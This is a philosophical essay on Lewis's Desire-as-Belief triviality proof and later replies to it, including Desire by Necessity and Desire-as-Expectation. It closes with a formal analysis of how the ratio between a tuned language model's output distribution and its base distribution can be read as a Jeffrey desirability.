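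Gregory sets Lewis's objection aside in a footnote, to return to it elsewhere. But his view differs from the one Lewis refuted. As Milona explains in a review of Gregory's 2021 book, the strength of a desire on this view depends on how weighty you believe the reason is, not on how sure you are that you have one. Someone who is certain that she has a slight reason to buy a scarf has only a weak desire to buy it. If having that reason made buying the scarf good, Lewis's equation would give her the strongest possible desire to buy it.

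A difficulty remains when people are unsure how weighty a reason is. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that her reason has a weight of 0.9 and a 50% chance that it has a weight of 0.1. Her desire should presumably be somewhere in between, say 0.5. But if a desire of strength 0.5 is the belief that the reason has a weight of 0.5, she must believe something she is certain is false. Collins uses this kind of argument to reject the claim that desiring A to degree x is being certain that A is good to degree x. So a theory like Gregory's needs an account of uncertainty about weight, which brings back the questions decision theory was meant to answer.

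Critics also doubt that desires follow the evidence as closely as beliefs do. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, grants that your desire for a third coffee may disappear when you remember that it would make you sick, but argues that Gregory overestimates how often this happens. McCormack thinks desires are more like perceptions of value, which can persist when we know better, just as two lines can still look unequal after we have measured them and found them equal. Milona adapts an old example in which someone hot and thirsty feels drawn to a vat of creamy red paint because it looks like a strawberry smoothie, though they know they have no reason to drink it.

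Gregory could say that the person feels thirst but has no desire for the paint. In any case, Lewis's equation concerns only rational agents, whose desires and beliefs might match better than ours, so the example doesn't count against it. Lewis's proof is more troubling for the idea that desire is belief, because it shows that a mismatch arises even in someone who responds to evidence perfectly.

McCormack lists a 2018 paper by Campbell among defences of a similar view. In a 2017 reply to Lewis, Campbell had argued that anyone who accepts Desire-as-Belief must treat the credence in Å as already conditional on A, in which case no news could make the credence in Å differ from the credence in Å given A.

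## Does desire as expected goodness escape the theorem?

Most of the replies so far keep Lewis's idea that the strength of a desire is a degree of confidence that something is good. Bradley and Stefánsson reject that idea because of a case in which nobody learns anything.

You are sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, when both fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good if Ann survived, and equally certain about Bob. You also find it about twice as desirable that both survive as that only one does. Desire-as-Belief requires your credence that it would be good if both survived to be about twice your credence that it would be good if Ann survived. If your credence about Ann is 0.99, your credence about both would have to be about 1.98, but no credence can exceed 1.

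A defender could insist that your credence about Ann should be no more than 0.5. You would then be no surer that her survival would be good than that a fair coin will land heads, and with six friends in the water the limit for each falls to one in six. Or the defender could say that the second survival adds little. With credences of 0.9 for Ann and 0.95 for both, the survival of both would be only about 5% more desirable than Ann's. But after pulling Ann out, you would still take a considerable risk to reach Bob, and that hardly seems irrational.

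Desire-as-Belief gives "twice as desirable" a meaning, even though desirabilities have no natural zero, because equating desirability with a credence supplies a zero and a unit. If it is certainly bad for both friends to drown, then saying that both surviving is twice as desirable as Ann alone surviving means that you would be indifferent between Ann alone surviving and a coin toss that decides whether both survive or neither does. Not everyone would be indifferent, but a rational person could be, and that is enough to refute a thesis about all rational agents.

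Rejecting Invariance doesn't help, and neither does restricting what an agent can learn, because the case involves no change of mind. Bradley and Stefánsson add that the case refutes the simple causal versions of the thesis, since the causal value of saving both friends is about twice that of saving one.

### Desire as a conditional credence

An older repair changes which credence we compare with the desire. Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposed using the credence that A is good given that A is true. In a passage that Piller quotes in *Doing What Is Best*, Price says that we should assess a possible outcome "under the hypothesis that it is the actual outcome". Lewis called the resulting thesis Desire as Conditional Belief:

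V(A) = C(Å given A).

In Price's example, a nephew is waiting to inherit from Aunt Agatha. With the figures used earlier, C(Å) is 0.3, but C(Å given A) and V(A) are both 0.5, so A is evidence for its own goodness. Price's equation therefore holds where Desire-as-Belief fails, and it still holds after the nephew learns that she has died.

Lewis replied that this thesis is really another one, Desire by Necessity, in which a single proposition G, saying that things are good, does the work of all the separate goodness propositions:

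V(A) = C(G given A).

To see why, we can apply Price's equation to a complete description of one possible world. The proposition that the world is good is either true or false in that world, so its credence given the description is 1 or 0, and the world's desirability must be too. We can define G as the proposition that is true in exactly the worlds with desirability 1. By Jeffrey's formula, V(A) is then the share of A's credence that lies in G, which is C(G given A). G doesn't change when the agent learns something, because the goodness propositions that define it don't change.

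So Price's thesis concerns how good things are overall if A is true, and has little to do with the merits of A itself. This helps answer an objection from Piller, who imagines people convinced that our world contains every good thing and nothing else. They don't know whether A will happen, but they are certain that it will be good if it does and good if it doesn't. Price's equation therefore gives both A and not-A a desirability of 1. Piller finds this inconsistent, since such people can't think that A and its negation are both among the good things. But if desirability measures how good things will be overall, A and not-A should be equally desirable to them, because people who are sure that all will be well have no reason to hope for one over the other.

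### Why Desire by Necessity is consistent

Two short calculations show that Desire by Necessity obeys the rules that Desire-as-Belief breaks. The first concerns Jeffrey's formula. Divide A into exclusive cases S, each with positive credence, and put C(G given A and S) in place of V(A and S):

Σ C(S given A) × C(G given A and S)
= Σ [C(A and S) / C(A)] × [C(G and A and S) / C(A and S)]
= Σ C(G and A and S) / C(A)
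= C(G and A) / C(A)
= C(G given A).

The credences C(A and S) cancel, and the remaining terms add up to the credence in "G and A". A conditional credence is therefore already the kind of average that desirability has to be.

The second calculation shows that the equation still holds after the agent learns any proposition E, provided the values of complete worlds stay fixed. The new desirability of A is the old desirability of "A and E", which is C(G given A and E). By conditionalization, the new credence in G given A is also C(G given A and E).

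We can test the thesis on the news that defeated Desire-as-Belief. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 that the council will build the bridge (A), 0.4 that things are good (G) if it does, and 0.7 that things are good if it doesn't. The credence that it won't build and that things are not good is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Learning "A or G" removes this 0.15 and divides everything else by 0.85. C(G) rises from 0.55 to about 0.65, but C(G given A) stays at 0.4, and so does V(A). No conflict arises, because the thesis ties V(A) to C(G given A) and not to C(G). In the wine-stain example, each answer's chance of being good was a conditional credence of the same form.

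Lewis accepted all this. According to Campbell, he called the thesis "comparatively simple and unproblematic" and did not try to refute it. He objected instead that it is "not the right form of anti-Humeanism".

Putting G in place of A shows what bothered him. C(G given G) is 1, so every rational agent must desire G to the highest degree and give not-G a desirability of 0. No belief produces this desire and no evidence can weaken it. Beliefs only help the agent judge which other things go with G, much as a Humean would expect, except that everyone has the same ultimate aim.

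Campbell reconstructs the complaint by separating two Humean claims. One is that an agent's beliefs do not fix their desires. The other is that two rational agents who started with the same credences and have the same evidence can still want different things. Desire by Necessity is incompatible with both. Lewis was looking for a more moderate opponent, who denies the first claim but accepts the second, and he thought Price had offered the extreme view instead.

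Campbell objects that Lewis overlooks the order of the quantifiers. The extreme view is that one G measures value for every rational agent. A weaker view is that every rational agent has a G that measures value for that agent, which allows yours to differ from mine. Lewis's proof against Desire-as-Belief is about one agent's change of mind, so it applies even if Å differs from person to person, and Campbell thinks Lewis meant it to differ.

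The weaker view allows rational people to disagree in their desires even when they have exactly the same credences, because they can have different Gs. But something other than their credences must then determine which G each of them has. If their basic desires determine it, a Humean can accept the formula too.

### Several levels of goodness

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argued that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept a formula of this kind. His thesis, Desire-as-Expectation, also allows goodness to come in degrees. Let Gᵢ be the proposition that the world is good to degree i. Then

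V(A) = Σ i × C(Gᵢ given A).

Desire by Necessity is the special case in which the only degrees are 0 and 1. It still has trouble with the drowning friends. If you are certain that the outcome in which only Ann survives is good, C(G given that outcome) is 1, the maximum, so the outcome in which both survive cannot have a higher value.

The trouble disappears with more levels of goodness. Suppose the world is good to degree 0 if both drown, 0.5 if only one survives and 1 if both survive. You can be certain that Ann's survival alone would be better than both drowning and still find it half as desirable as the survival of both. If you think Bob has a 20% chance of surviving given that Ann does, the desirability of her survival is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

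Bradley and Stefánsson show that the thesis follows from Jeffrey's formula once the levels exist. Every world in Gᵢ has value i, so any average of their values is also i, and V(A and Gᵢ) = i. Jeffrey's formula, with the levels as its cases, then gives Broome's equation. A causal decision theorist can derive a causal version in the same way.

This makes Broome's thesis very safe but less informative about motivation. For Broome, Humeans and anti-Humeans disagree about what makes a world good. Humeans think that people's desires ultimately determine it, and anti-Humeans think that something else does. The equation does not settle this disagreement. Broome also insists, in a sentence that Piller quotes, that "an expectation is not a belief". An average of possible degrees of goodness need not be a degree that the agent thinks possible. In the example above, you desire Ann's survival to degree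 0.6, but you are certain that the world will not be good to degree 0.6.

### A conditional credence hidden in Desire-as-Belief

Campbell argues that Desire-as-Belief has always been about a conditional credence. He starts from the result that, under Desire-as-Belief, H (the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains) has a desirability of 1 and not-H has a desirability of 0.

Since the thesis equates every desirability with a credence, no desirability is above 1 or below 0. The desirability of H is an average over the ways in which H could be true, and an average can reach the maximum only if everything in it does. Therefore "A and H" has a desirability of 1 and, by the same reasoning, "A and not-H" has a desirability of 0. Jeffrey's formula gives

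V(A) = C(H given A) × 1 + C(not-H given A) × 0 = C(H given A).

Desire-as-Belief says that V(A) is also C(Å), so

C(Å) = C(H given A).

Campbell reaches this last equation by conditionalizing on A, a step that relies on Invariance. The limits of 0 and 1 give the same result without Invariance.

Campbell concludes that Lewis begged the question. Lewis's proof treats A and Å as two overlapping regions, so that new evidence can enlarge one without changing how much of the other it covers. Campbell argues that if C(Å) is really a credence in H given A, conditionalizing on A a second time changes nothing, so C(Å given A) must always equal C(Å).

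But the equation C(Å) = C(H given A) means only that the two numbers are equal. If Å is a proposition, it is true in some possibilities and false in others, and its credence changes with news as any other proposition's does. In the original bridge example, learning "A or Å" raised C(Å) but left every credence given A unchanged, including C(H given A), so the equation no longer held. Since Desire-as-Belief implies the equation, that thesis fails too. Someone who replies that Å is not a proposition, and that "C(Å)" is another way of writing C(H given A), has given up Desire-as-Belief for Desire by Necessity or its agent-relative version.

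### The same problem with "if"

Campbell's equation requires a proposition whose credence always equals a conditional credence, and Lewis argued in 1976 that there is generally no such proposition. He was arguing against Stalnaker's Thesis, the claim that the credence in "if A, then B" equals the credence in B given A. Russell and Hawthorne give a short version of his proof. Anyone who becomes certain that B is false has zero credence in B given A, and so, under the thesis, must have zero credence in the conditional. This makes the conditional incompatible with B being false. Learning that Andrew is happy if he is at the talk would then mean learning that he is happy, even if you had no idea whether he was there.

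The same method works on C(Å) = C(H given A). Take any A that could be true whether or not things are good.

1. Someone who learns H is certain of H given A, so C(Å given H) = 1.
2. Someone who learns not-H has no credence in H given A, so C(Å given not-H) = 0.
3. Averaging the two gives C(Å) = C(H) × 1 + C(not-H) × 0 = C(H).
4. Therefore C(H given A) = C(H), and V(A) = C(H).

The last line holds for every such A, so the agent finds them all equally desirable. The second line is almost as bad, because it implies that learning that it would be good for the rain to stop is the same as learning that things are good. This proof does not use Invariance, and the agent never has to learn anything as contrived as "A or Å". It does assume that the agent could learn whether H is true. Bradley and List could resist this assumption, since they guarantee their version of Desire-as-Belief only when agents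 learn facts.

Campbell anticipates that Lewis might use this earlier result against him. He replies that this would be a different argument from the one Lewis gave, and that the earlier result is controversial. The first reply is fair but doesn't help Desire-as-Belief. As for the second, many philosophers escape the result about conditionals by denying that conditionals express propositions, but a believer in Desire-as-Belief can't deny that Å is a proposition without changing the thesis.

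Another possible escape is to require the equality only for credences that somebody could reasonably have. Lewis accepts this restriction in *Probabilities of Conditionals II*. But he argues that conditionalizing is the right response to new evidence, so it should lead from one reasonable state of belief to another, and the proof needs only such steps. His case against Desire-as-Belief relies on the same assumption.

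Ittay Nissan-Rozen has questioned how much this sort of test can prove. *Jeffrey conditionalization, the principal principle, the desire as belief thesis* (2013) shows that updating by Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence can also violate Lewis's own Principal Principle, which says roughly that your credences should match what you think the objective chances are. Lewis's reason for rejecting the other theses would then count against a principle he thought obviously right. This is a problem for the 1988 proof, which uses Jeffrey's rule, whereas the four steps above use only ordinary conditionalization.

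*Desire, belief, and conditional belief* (Etlin 2008) treats the problems of desire and "if" together. Emotivists say that judgements of value express desires rather than beliefs about goodness. Similarly, some philosophers say that a conditional expresses a conditional belief and doesn't state a proposition. Lewis's position on conditionals was close to this. He accepted Ernest Adams's view that conditional probability measures how assertable "if A, then B" is, but denied that it measures how likely the sentence is to be true. The counterpart for desire would be to keep V(A) = C(G given A) and deny that any belief in "A is good" has the same strength.

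Etlin remarks that Lewis's proof seems to leave desires as, at best, conditional beliefs about goodness. He argues that causal decision theory offers more, because it lets a desire match a belief in a conditional about what would happen if the agent acted. Collins's proof about imaging supports this, since it supplies a fixed proposition, but the devil's game showed that imaging can leave out a known risk.

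### Nissan-Rozen's theorem

Nissan-Rozen's *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* (2015) treats Desire by Necessity and Desire-as-Expectation as one thesis under two names, and proves that it is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

The thesis is compatible with both Jeffrey's formula and conditionalization. In the example with G, the agent was unsure whether the council would build the bridge and whether things were good, and the equation held both before and after the news. The theorem's other conditions must therefore require something more, and a believer in expected goodness can answer the theorem by rejecting one of them.

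Bradley and Stefánsson cite Nissan-Rozen for his discussion of an intuitive further requirement, which they call the Principal Moral Principle. It says that the desirability of A, given that A is good to degree i, is i. This conflicts with expected goodness for the same reason that Russell and Hawthorne's Exact Value did. Once you learn that Ann and Bob have both survived, the expectational thesis makes their survivals equally desirable, even if you also learn that one is better than the other.

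Someone who wants to keep the expectational thesis should probably accept the principle only for whole worlds. In that version, the desirability of A is i, given that the world is good to degree i. This follows from Jeffrey's formula and causes no trouble, but it does not measure the goodness of Ann's survival separately from everything else.

Nissan-Rozen (2011), in *Doing the best one can (while trying to do better)*, argued that a consistent account of moral uncertainty should avoid degrees of goodness and use only degrees of belief in comparisons, such as the judgement that one act is morally better than another. He then found that an account of this kind also runs into a triviality result.

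### Goodness propositions whose contents change

Bradley and Stefánsson have a different worry about Broome's thesis. They reject Invariance because they keep the desirability of a tautology constant. But learning A doesn't change any credence conditional on A, so Broome's formula seems to leave V(A) unchanged, as Invariance requires. Since they derive the formula from Jeffrey's theory, that theory appears to contradict itself.

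Their solution lets the contents of the propositions Gᵢ change. Gᵢ is the set of worlds with desirability i, so a world moves to another set when its desirability changes. In the market square, suppose the agent has a credence of 0.25 in the ban on cars and assigns the tautology a desirability of zero. The world in which the town bans cars and quiet matters more then has desirability 0.65, and the world in which it bans cars but parking matters more has desirability −0.35. With credences of 0.8 and 0.2 in these worlds given the ban, V(ban) is 0.8 × 0.65 − 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.45. When the agent learns of the ban, their desirabilities fall to 0.2 and −0.8. The credences given the ban are still 0.8 and 0.2, but V(ban) is now 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

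The first world is still better than the second by the same amount, so only the labels have moved.

Bradley and Stefánsson then use changing contents for something more ambitious. They defend a generalised Desire-as-Belief, in which Åᵢ says that A is good to degree i:

V(A) = Σ i × C(Åᵢ).

These credences are unconditional. The natural way to reconcile them with Broome's formula is to set C(Åᵢ) equal to C(Gᵢ given A), but Lewis's result about conditionals rules out equalities of this kind. Broome refused to equate the two for that reason. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that Lewis's result applies only to propositions with fixed contents, and that the contents of both Åᵢ and Gᵢ change as the agent learns.

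This reply needs a much larger change than the one in the market square. When the nephew knows the state of the economy, he should be certain either that his aunt's death is good to degree 1 or that it is good to degree 0. When his credence that the economy is healthy is 0.3, his expected degree of goodness is 0.3, but V(A) is 0.5. Moving the zero point subtracts the same amount from both figures, so the gap of 0.2 remains. The gap closes only if "her death is good to degree 1" becomes true in some possibilities where the economy is in recession, or changes in some other way that relabelling doesn't explain.

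So the generalised thesis is consistent because it lets the contents depend on the desire, as Hájek and Pettit's indexical version does. It improves on their version by handling the case of the drowning friends, but it still does not explain why the nephew's doubts about the economy should alter what it is for his aunt's death to be good.

Piller offers such an account in discussing an objection by Graham Oddie. Oddie notes that the nephew could be certain that the death is good to degree 0.5, then learn of a recession and become certain that it is good to degree 0. Conditionalization never allows a certainty to turn into its opposite. Oddie compares beliefs about goodness to the belief that it is raining, which someone can be certain is false on Monday and certain is true on Tuesday. For Piller, a degree of goodness just is an expectation of goodness, so the news changes what the belief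 is about. But this makes the nephew's belief that the death is good to degree 0.5 a belief about his own expectations.

### The number and the proposition

Once each world has a fixed value between 0 and 1, it is easy to find a proposition whose credence conditional on A equals V(A). Suppose a spinner, independent of everything else, is equally likely to stop anywhere from 0 to 1, and let G* be the proposition that it stops below the world's degree of goodness. Conditional on only Ann surviving, the credence in G* is 0.5. Conditional on both friends surviving, it is 1. In general C(G* given A) = V(A), and this stays true whatever the agent learns, unless the news is about the spinner. But G* is partly about a spinner, so an agent can be 50% confident in it while being certain how good things are.

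Philosophers therefore broadly agree that desire and expected goodness are numerically equal, though they differ over the choice of scale and whether to use causal or evidential measures. They disagree about whether an agent's unconditional credence in a single proposition about A's goodness can equal that number and stay equal to it as the agent learns. Lewis's proof shows that, with a fixed proposition and ordinary learning, this is possible only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson allow the proposition to change, but critics can fairly ask whether it is then still the same belief.

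It is also unclear whether an anti-Humean needs such a proposition. Broome thinks it is enough that beliefs about the good, together with other beliefs, can produce the desires that move us. Piller agrees that anti-Humeans should say this, but thinks it still commits them to something like Desire-as-Belief, because anyone who believes that an act is best should want to do it. That last claim is about all-or-nothing belief and the ranking of acts, so someone can accept it without equating any degree of desire with a degree of belief.

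## Does comparing the tuned and base distributions give a desirability?

Desire by Necessity equates the desirability of A with C(G given A), where G is the fixed proposition that things are good. The comparison reading of a tuned language model leads to an equation of nearly the same form. It treats the base distribution p0 as the credence and the tuned-to-base ratio, π(A)/p0(A), as the candidate for desirability. In the stain example, this ratio ranked the answers in their order of goodness, c, b, a. But the desirability of "A or B", for incompatible A and B, must also be a weighted average of the desirabilities of A and B, and π by itself failed that test.

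### The ratio is an average

We can start from the formula for the ideal tuned distribution, which has a short proof. Developers want the π that maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p0. Written out, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/p0(y))].

Let π\*(y) stand for p0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/p0(y)) + β ln Z. If we substitute this for r(y), the p0 terms cancel, which leaves

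β ln Z − β × Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π\*(y)).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum is the divergence of π from π\*, which is zero if they are the same distribution and positive otherwise, so π\* is the single best choice.

Korbak and colleagues used this result in 2022 to explain why tuning on human feedback needs a penalty, but the mathematics is older. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which repeats the proof, notes that it was already known in research that treats control as inference. In the 2023 paper that introduced direct preference optimization, Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward. Given π and p0, the reward is β ln(π(y)/p0(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The first term is the implicit reward.

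To get the ratio for a proposition A that covers several responses, we add up their tuned probabilities and divide by p0(A):

π(A)/p0(A) = Σ p0(y given A) × exp(r(y)/β)/Z.

The sum runs over the responses in A. This is Jeffrey's formula, with p0 as the credence and exp(r(y)/β)/Z as the desirability of each response. Let D(A) be the ratio of A's tuned probability to its base probability. In the stain example, D is 0.556 for a and 1.389 for b. Under the base model, a is twice as probable as b, so D("a or b") should be two-thirds of 0.556 plus one-third of 1.389, which is 0.833. Dividing the tuned probability of "a or b" by its base probability, 0.75/0.9, gives the same figure.

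The proposition that the model gives some answer has a ratio of 1, because both distributions assign it probability 1. A reply with a ratio above 1 is therefore better news than the base model's average reply. Unfinished replies also have ratios. The ratio for "Use" is an average over all the replies that begin with that word, and we can calculate it from the two models' next-token probabilities without listing those replies.

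However, the ratio of any two distributions averages as a desirability should, as long as the one we divide by is never zero. We could divide a sentence's probability in cookbooks by its probability in newspapers and get the desirabilities of an agent who wants text to sound like a cookbook. So the formula shows that the ratio can serve as a desirability, but the ratio measures goodness only if the reward used in tuning does.

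The derivation suggests that, on the comparison reading, β might correspond to a mind's attitude to risk, with a smaller β meaning a greater willingness to gamble on a high reward. The desirability of a response is exp(r/β), where r is its reward. Exponentials rise ever more steeply, so a few very high rewards can outweigh many low ones. Suppose that replies beginning with "Soak" all score 0.5, while 30% of those beginning with "Use" score 0.9 and 70% score 0.2, for an average of 0.41. With β at 1, the average of exp(r/β) is about 1.65 for "Soak" and 1.59 for "Use", so the ratio is higher for "Soak". With β at 0.1, the averages are about 148 and 2,436, so the ratio is higher for "Use".

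### From the ratio to the chance of being good

In the stain example, exp(r/β) was each answer's chance of being good. More generally, suppose that the chance of G given a response y is k × exp(r(y)/β) for some constant k. Let P be a probability function that covers both the response and whether things are good, and that agrees with p0 about the responses. The overall chance P(G) is then k × Z, and Bayes' theorem gives two results:

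π(A) = P(A given G)

P(G given A) = P(G) × π(A)/p0(A).

Rejection sampling, which draws responses from the base model and discards the unacceptable ones, helps show the difference between these two quantities. Korbak and colleagues describe it as a way to imitate a tuned model without training one. If we draw 1,000 answers about the wine stain, we expect 600 of a, 300 of b and 100 of c. If we keep only the good ones, we expect to keep 120 of a, 150 of b and 90 of c, or 360 in all. The tuned probability of c is the share of kept answers that are c, 90/360 = 0.25, while the chance that c is good is the share of c answers that we keep, 90/100 = 0.9.

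Multiplying the three ratios by P(G), which is 0.36, gives the original chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. For "a or b", 0.36 × 0.833 = 0.3, which matches the 270 we keep out of 900. Under this assumption about reward, the ratio is the desirability that Desire by Necessity assigns, divided by P(G).

But we can't recover P(G) from the two distributions. If every chance were half as large, at 0.1, 0.25 and 0.45, the products and their sum would also halve, so the tuned probabilities would not change. We can only conclude that P(G) is at most 0.4, because the ratio for c is 2.5 and no chance can exceed 1. The ratios imply that c is 4.5 times as likely to be good as a, but they are compatible with c being certain to work and with c hardly ever working.

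This matters most when we compare prompts. Suppose every reply the base model might give to one prompt has a 95% chance of being good, and every reply it might give to another has a 5% chance. Within each prompt the rewards are equal, so tuning changes nothing and every ratio is 1. An accurate critic, which predicts the reward itself, would give the two prompts very different values. The ratio measures how much better a reply is than what the base model would otherwise have said to the same prompt. This resembles the scale on which Bradley and Stefánsson keep the desirability of a tautology fixed, except that they subtract the expected value and the ratio divides by it.

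The proposition that plays the part of G also may not be the proposition that the response is good. For any reward with an upper limit, we can choose k small enough that some proposition will fit the formula. If a has a reward of 0.2, c has a reward of 0.9 and β is 0.1, the formula makes c about 1,100 times as likely as a to satisfy G. If those rewards were estimates of the probability that each response is good, c would be only 4.5 times as likely as a to be good.

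### Why the logarithm is not a desirability

Engineers usually work with the logarithm of the ratio, because logarithms turn the product of token probabilities into a sum. The implicit reward of a single response differs from its true reward only by a constant, but the implicit reward of a proposition that covers several responses is no longer an average of their rewards.

If β = 1 and each reward in the stain example is the logarithm of the answer's chance of being good, the rewards for a and b are −1.609 and −0.693. For "a or b", the logarithm of the ratio plus ln Z is ln 0.3 = −1.204. The average of the two rewards, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is −1.304. The logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms, so the log ratio plus ln Z overstates the average reward unless all the responses in the group have the same reward.

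Averaging the rewards with the tuned model's weights doesn't help, since it gives about −1.100. That is higher than −1.204 by 0.104, the expected penalty for departing from the base model in choosing between a and b. So −1.204 is the expected reward minus future penalties that an accurate critic would predict once the reply had narrowed to a or b. That is a sensible quantity for training, but it isn't an average of the rewards.

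The ratio and its logarithm always rank propositions in the same order, because the logarithm rises whenever the ratio does, so someone who needs only the order can use either. Neither is guaranteed to rank groups of replies by their average reward, as "Soak" and "Use" showed.

### When everything is already good

If π(A) is P(A given G), the tuned model might be read as the base model after learning that things are good. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) interprets tuning similarly, treating the reward as the log likelihood, which measures how strongly the evidence supports each response. It adds that a strong penalty makes the update small.

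Suppose, then, that π is the agent's credence after learning G. The agent is certain of G, so its credence in G given any answer is 1, and Desire by Necessity gives every answer the highest possible desirability. Someone who is certain that the next answer will work has no reason to hope that it will be c. The ratio also fails to rank the answers if we start from π, because conditionalizing on G again changes nothing and π(A)/π(A) is always 1. The order c, b, a depends on comparing π with the credences of an agent who has not yet learned G.

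Making the update more modest by increasing β doesn't avoid this. The evidence then favours good answers less, but the agent still becomes certain of whatever it learns. To preserve some desires, the agent would have to become more confident of G without becoming certain of it. If its credence in G rose from 0.36 to 0.8 by Jeffrey conditionalization, its credence in G would be 0.64 given a, 0.88 given b and 0.98 given c. The answers would still be in the right order, but the agent's credences in them would be about 0.417, 0.380 and 0.203, which are not the tuned probabilities.

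Certainty about G would also be misplaced. When we kept only the good answers from 1,000 draws, we checked each one. A tuned model with the same distribution produces new answers that nobody has checked, and c still fails one time in ten. The chance that an answer drawn from π is good is 0.333 × 0.2 + 0.417 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.5, which is higher than the base model's 0.36 but well below 1. Certainty would be justified if the wording of a response determined whether it was good, as it may for a sum or a computer program that passes a reliable check.

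### Which distribution is the credence?

The comparison reading assumes that p0 is the credence. The uniqueness theorem for Jeffrey's theory suggests that we can't confirm this from the agent's preferences.

Broome's *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (1990) sets out the axioms that preferences must satisfy. The preferences must form a complete ranking and be continuous in a certain sense. If A and B are incompatible, "A or B" must rank between them. The remaining axiom, impartiality, concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose that A and B are incompatible and equally desirable, and that C is incompatible with both and either better or worse. If A and B are also equally probable, "A or C" and "B or C" should be equally desirable. Impartiality requires this test to give the same result for every such C.

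Suppose that a credence function C and a desirability function V represent such preferences. The theorem says that another pair, C′ and V′, represents the same preferences exactly when there are numbers a, b, c and d, with ad − bc greater than 0, such that for every proposition X

C′(X) = C(X) × [cV(X) + d]

V′(X) = [aV(X) + b] / [cV(X) + d].

The quantity in square brackets in the first line must be positive for every X and equal to 1 for a tautology, so that the new credences sum to 1. When c is zero, the credences stay the same and only the zero and unit of desirability change. Otherwise, the credences change too. Hájek and Pettit point out that an agent therefore has, strictly speaking, no single value function. They add that an equation between desires and credences can hold for one way of representing an agent and fail for another equally valid one.

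The forum post *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*, by Abram Demski, pictures such changes as rotations of arrows. Demski credits Vladimir Nesov with observing in 2009 that probability and utility can mix in this way, and Scott Garrabrant with the geometry. For a language model, the arrow for A has horizontal length p0(A) and vertical length p0(A) × D(A), where D(A) is the desirability of A. This product equals π(A), so the arrows plot π against p0.

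Setting a = 0, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 0 in the theorem rotates the picture by a right angle. The new credence is π and the new desirability is −1/D. The table compares the old and new pairs of credence and desirability for every proposition we can form from the three answers.

| Proposition | p0 | D | π | −1/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.556 | 0.333 | −1.8 |
| b | 0.3 | 1.389 | 0.417 | −0.72 |
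| c | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.25 | −0.4 |
| a or b | 0.9 | 0.833 | 0.75 | −1.2 |
| a or c | 0.7 | 0.833 | 0.583 | −1.2 |
| b or c | 0.4 | 1.667 | 0.667 | −0.6 |
| a, b or c | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The (values in the) last column satisfy the averaging rule. For "a or b", weighting by π gives [0.333 × (−1.8) + 0.417 × (−0.72)] / 0.75 = −1.2. The two desirability columns also rank all seven propositions in the same order, including the tie between "a or b" and "a or c". So these preferences fit both an agent who expects a and an agent who expects b. If both agents learned which answers are ruled out and conditionalized on that, their preferences would still agree, so this wouldn't tell them apart.

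The second agent is more optimistic than the first, because it thinks the better answers are more likely, but it is also more cautious, and the two differences cancel out. Comments on Demski's post compare this with the "risk-neutral" probabilities that traders use to price assets. A trader who dislikes risk can behave exactly like one who is indifferent to risk but thinks bad outcomes are more likely.

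Preferences, even about a coin toss, can identify an agent's credence only if we already know one of the agent's beliefs. Suppose we offer each agent a choice between reply b and a fair coin toss that gives a on heads and c on tails. With D as the desirability, the toss is worth (0.556 + 2.5)/2 = 1.528, more than the 1.389 for b. With −1/D, it is worth −1.1, less than the −0.72 for b. The agents would then choose differently, but only if both thought the coin was fair. If their preferences about the toss also agree, the second agent must think that the coin will land tails about 82% of the time. Broome explains that other versions of expected utility theory build in knowledge of such a belief by assigning outcomes to events such as coin tosses, whereas in Jeffrey's theory each proposition keeps its own probability when we join it to another.

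The second agent can also have its own goodness proposition. Suppose it thinks that a, b and c have chances of 0.9, 0.36 and 0.2 of being bad. Weighted by π, the overall chance of a bad answer is 0.5. If the agent learned that the answer would be bad, its credences in the three answers would become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which are the base probabilities. Conditioning on badness therefore turns the tuned distribution into the base distribution, just as conditioning on goodness turned the base distribution into the tuned one.

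This is a strange description of how developers made the models, and that history is a good reason for choosing p0. They trained the base model to predict text but didn't train the tuned model to predict which answers would follow. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that the base model does better on calibration tests. But these reasons come from training and forecasting records, not from what the agent prefers. The theorem also assumes that every proposition divides into smaller ones without end. A finite set of responses doesn't meet this condition, so even more pairs may fit the same preferences.

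### Two models in place of one

If desirability lies in a comparison between two distributions, developers could train both deliberately. Nesov suggests this in a comment on another of Demski's posts, *Dream, Truth, & Good*. One language model would learn probability, and the other would learn "shouldness", Nesov's term for probability times expected utility. Shouldness corresponds to π in the ratio. Expected utility would then come from the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

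Ordinary tuning already produces a pair of this kind, but it starts from a single pre-trained model. Nesov thinks such a model learns something between probability and shouldness, because nobody has supplied information about preferences. The proposal would therefore mix preference training into pre-training, so the two models could develop different internal mechanisms. It would also tie the system to a base model, because a search for the highest ratio could otherwise find very improbable text that only appears to have high utility. For example, if a nonsensical reply has a base probability of one in a trillion and an error in training raises it to one in a billion, its ratio is 1,000, compared with 2.5 for answer c.

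Demski objects that current training blends three abilities (imitating text, telling the truth and giving good answers). His post proposes keeping them in separate layers, rather than taking a ratio. The first layer would learn to imitate many authors, each represented by a list of numbers that the user could adjust. The second would be trained to add one more "author" who knows as much as possible, without damaging the ability to imitate the others. The third layer would use the second to reason about what is good, and most users would talk to the third.

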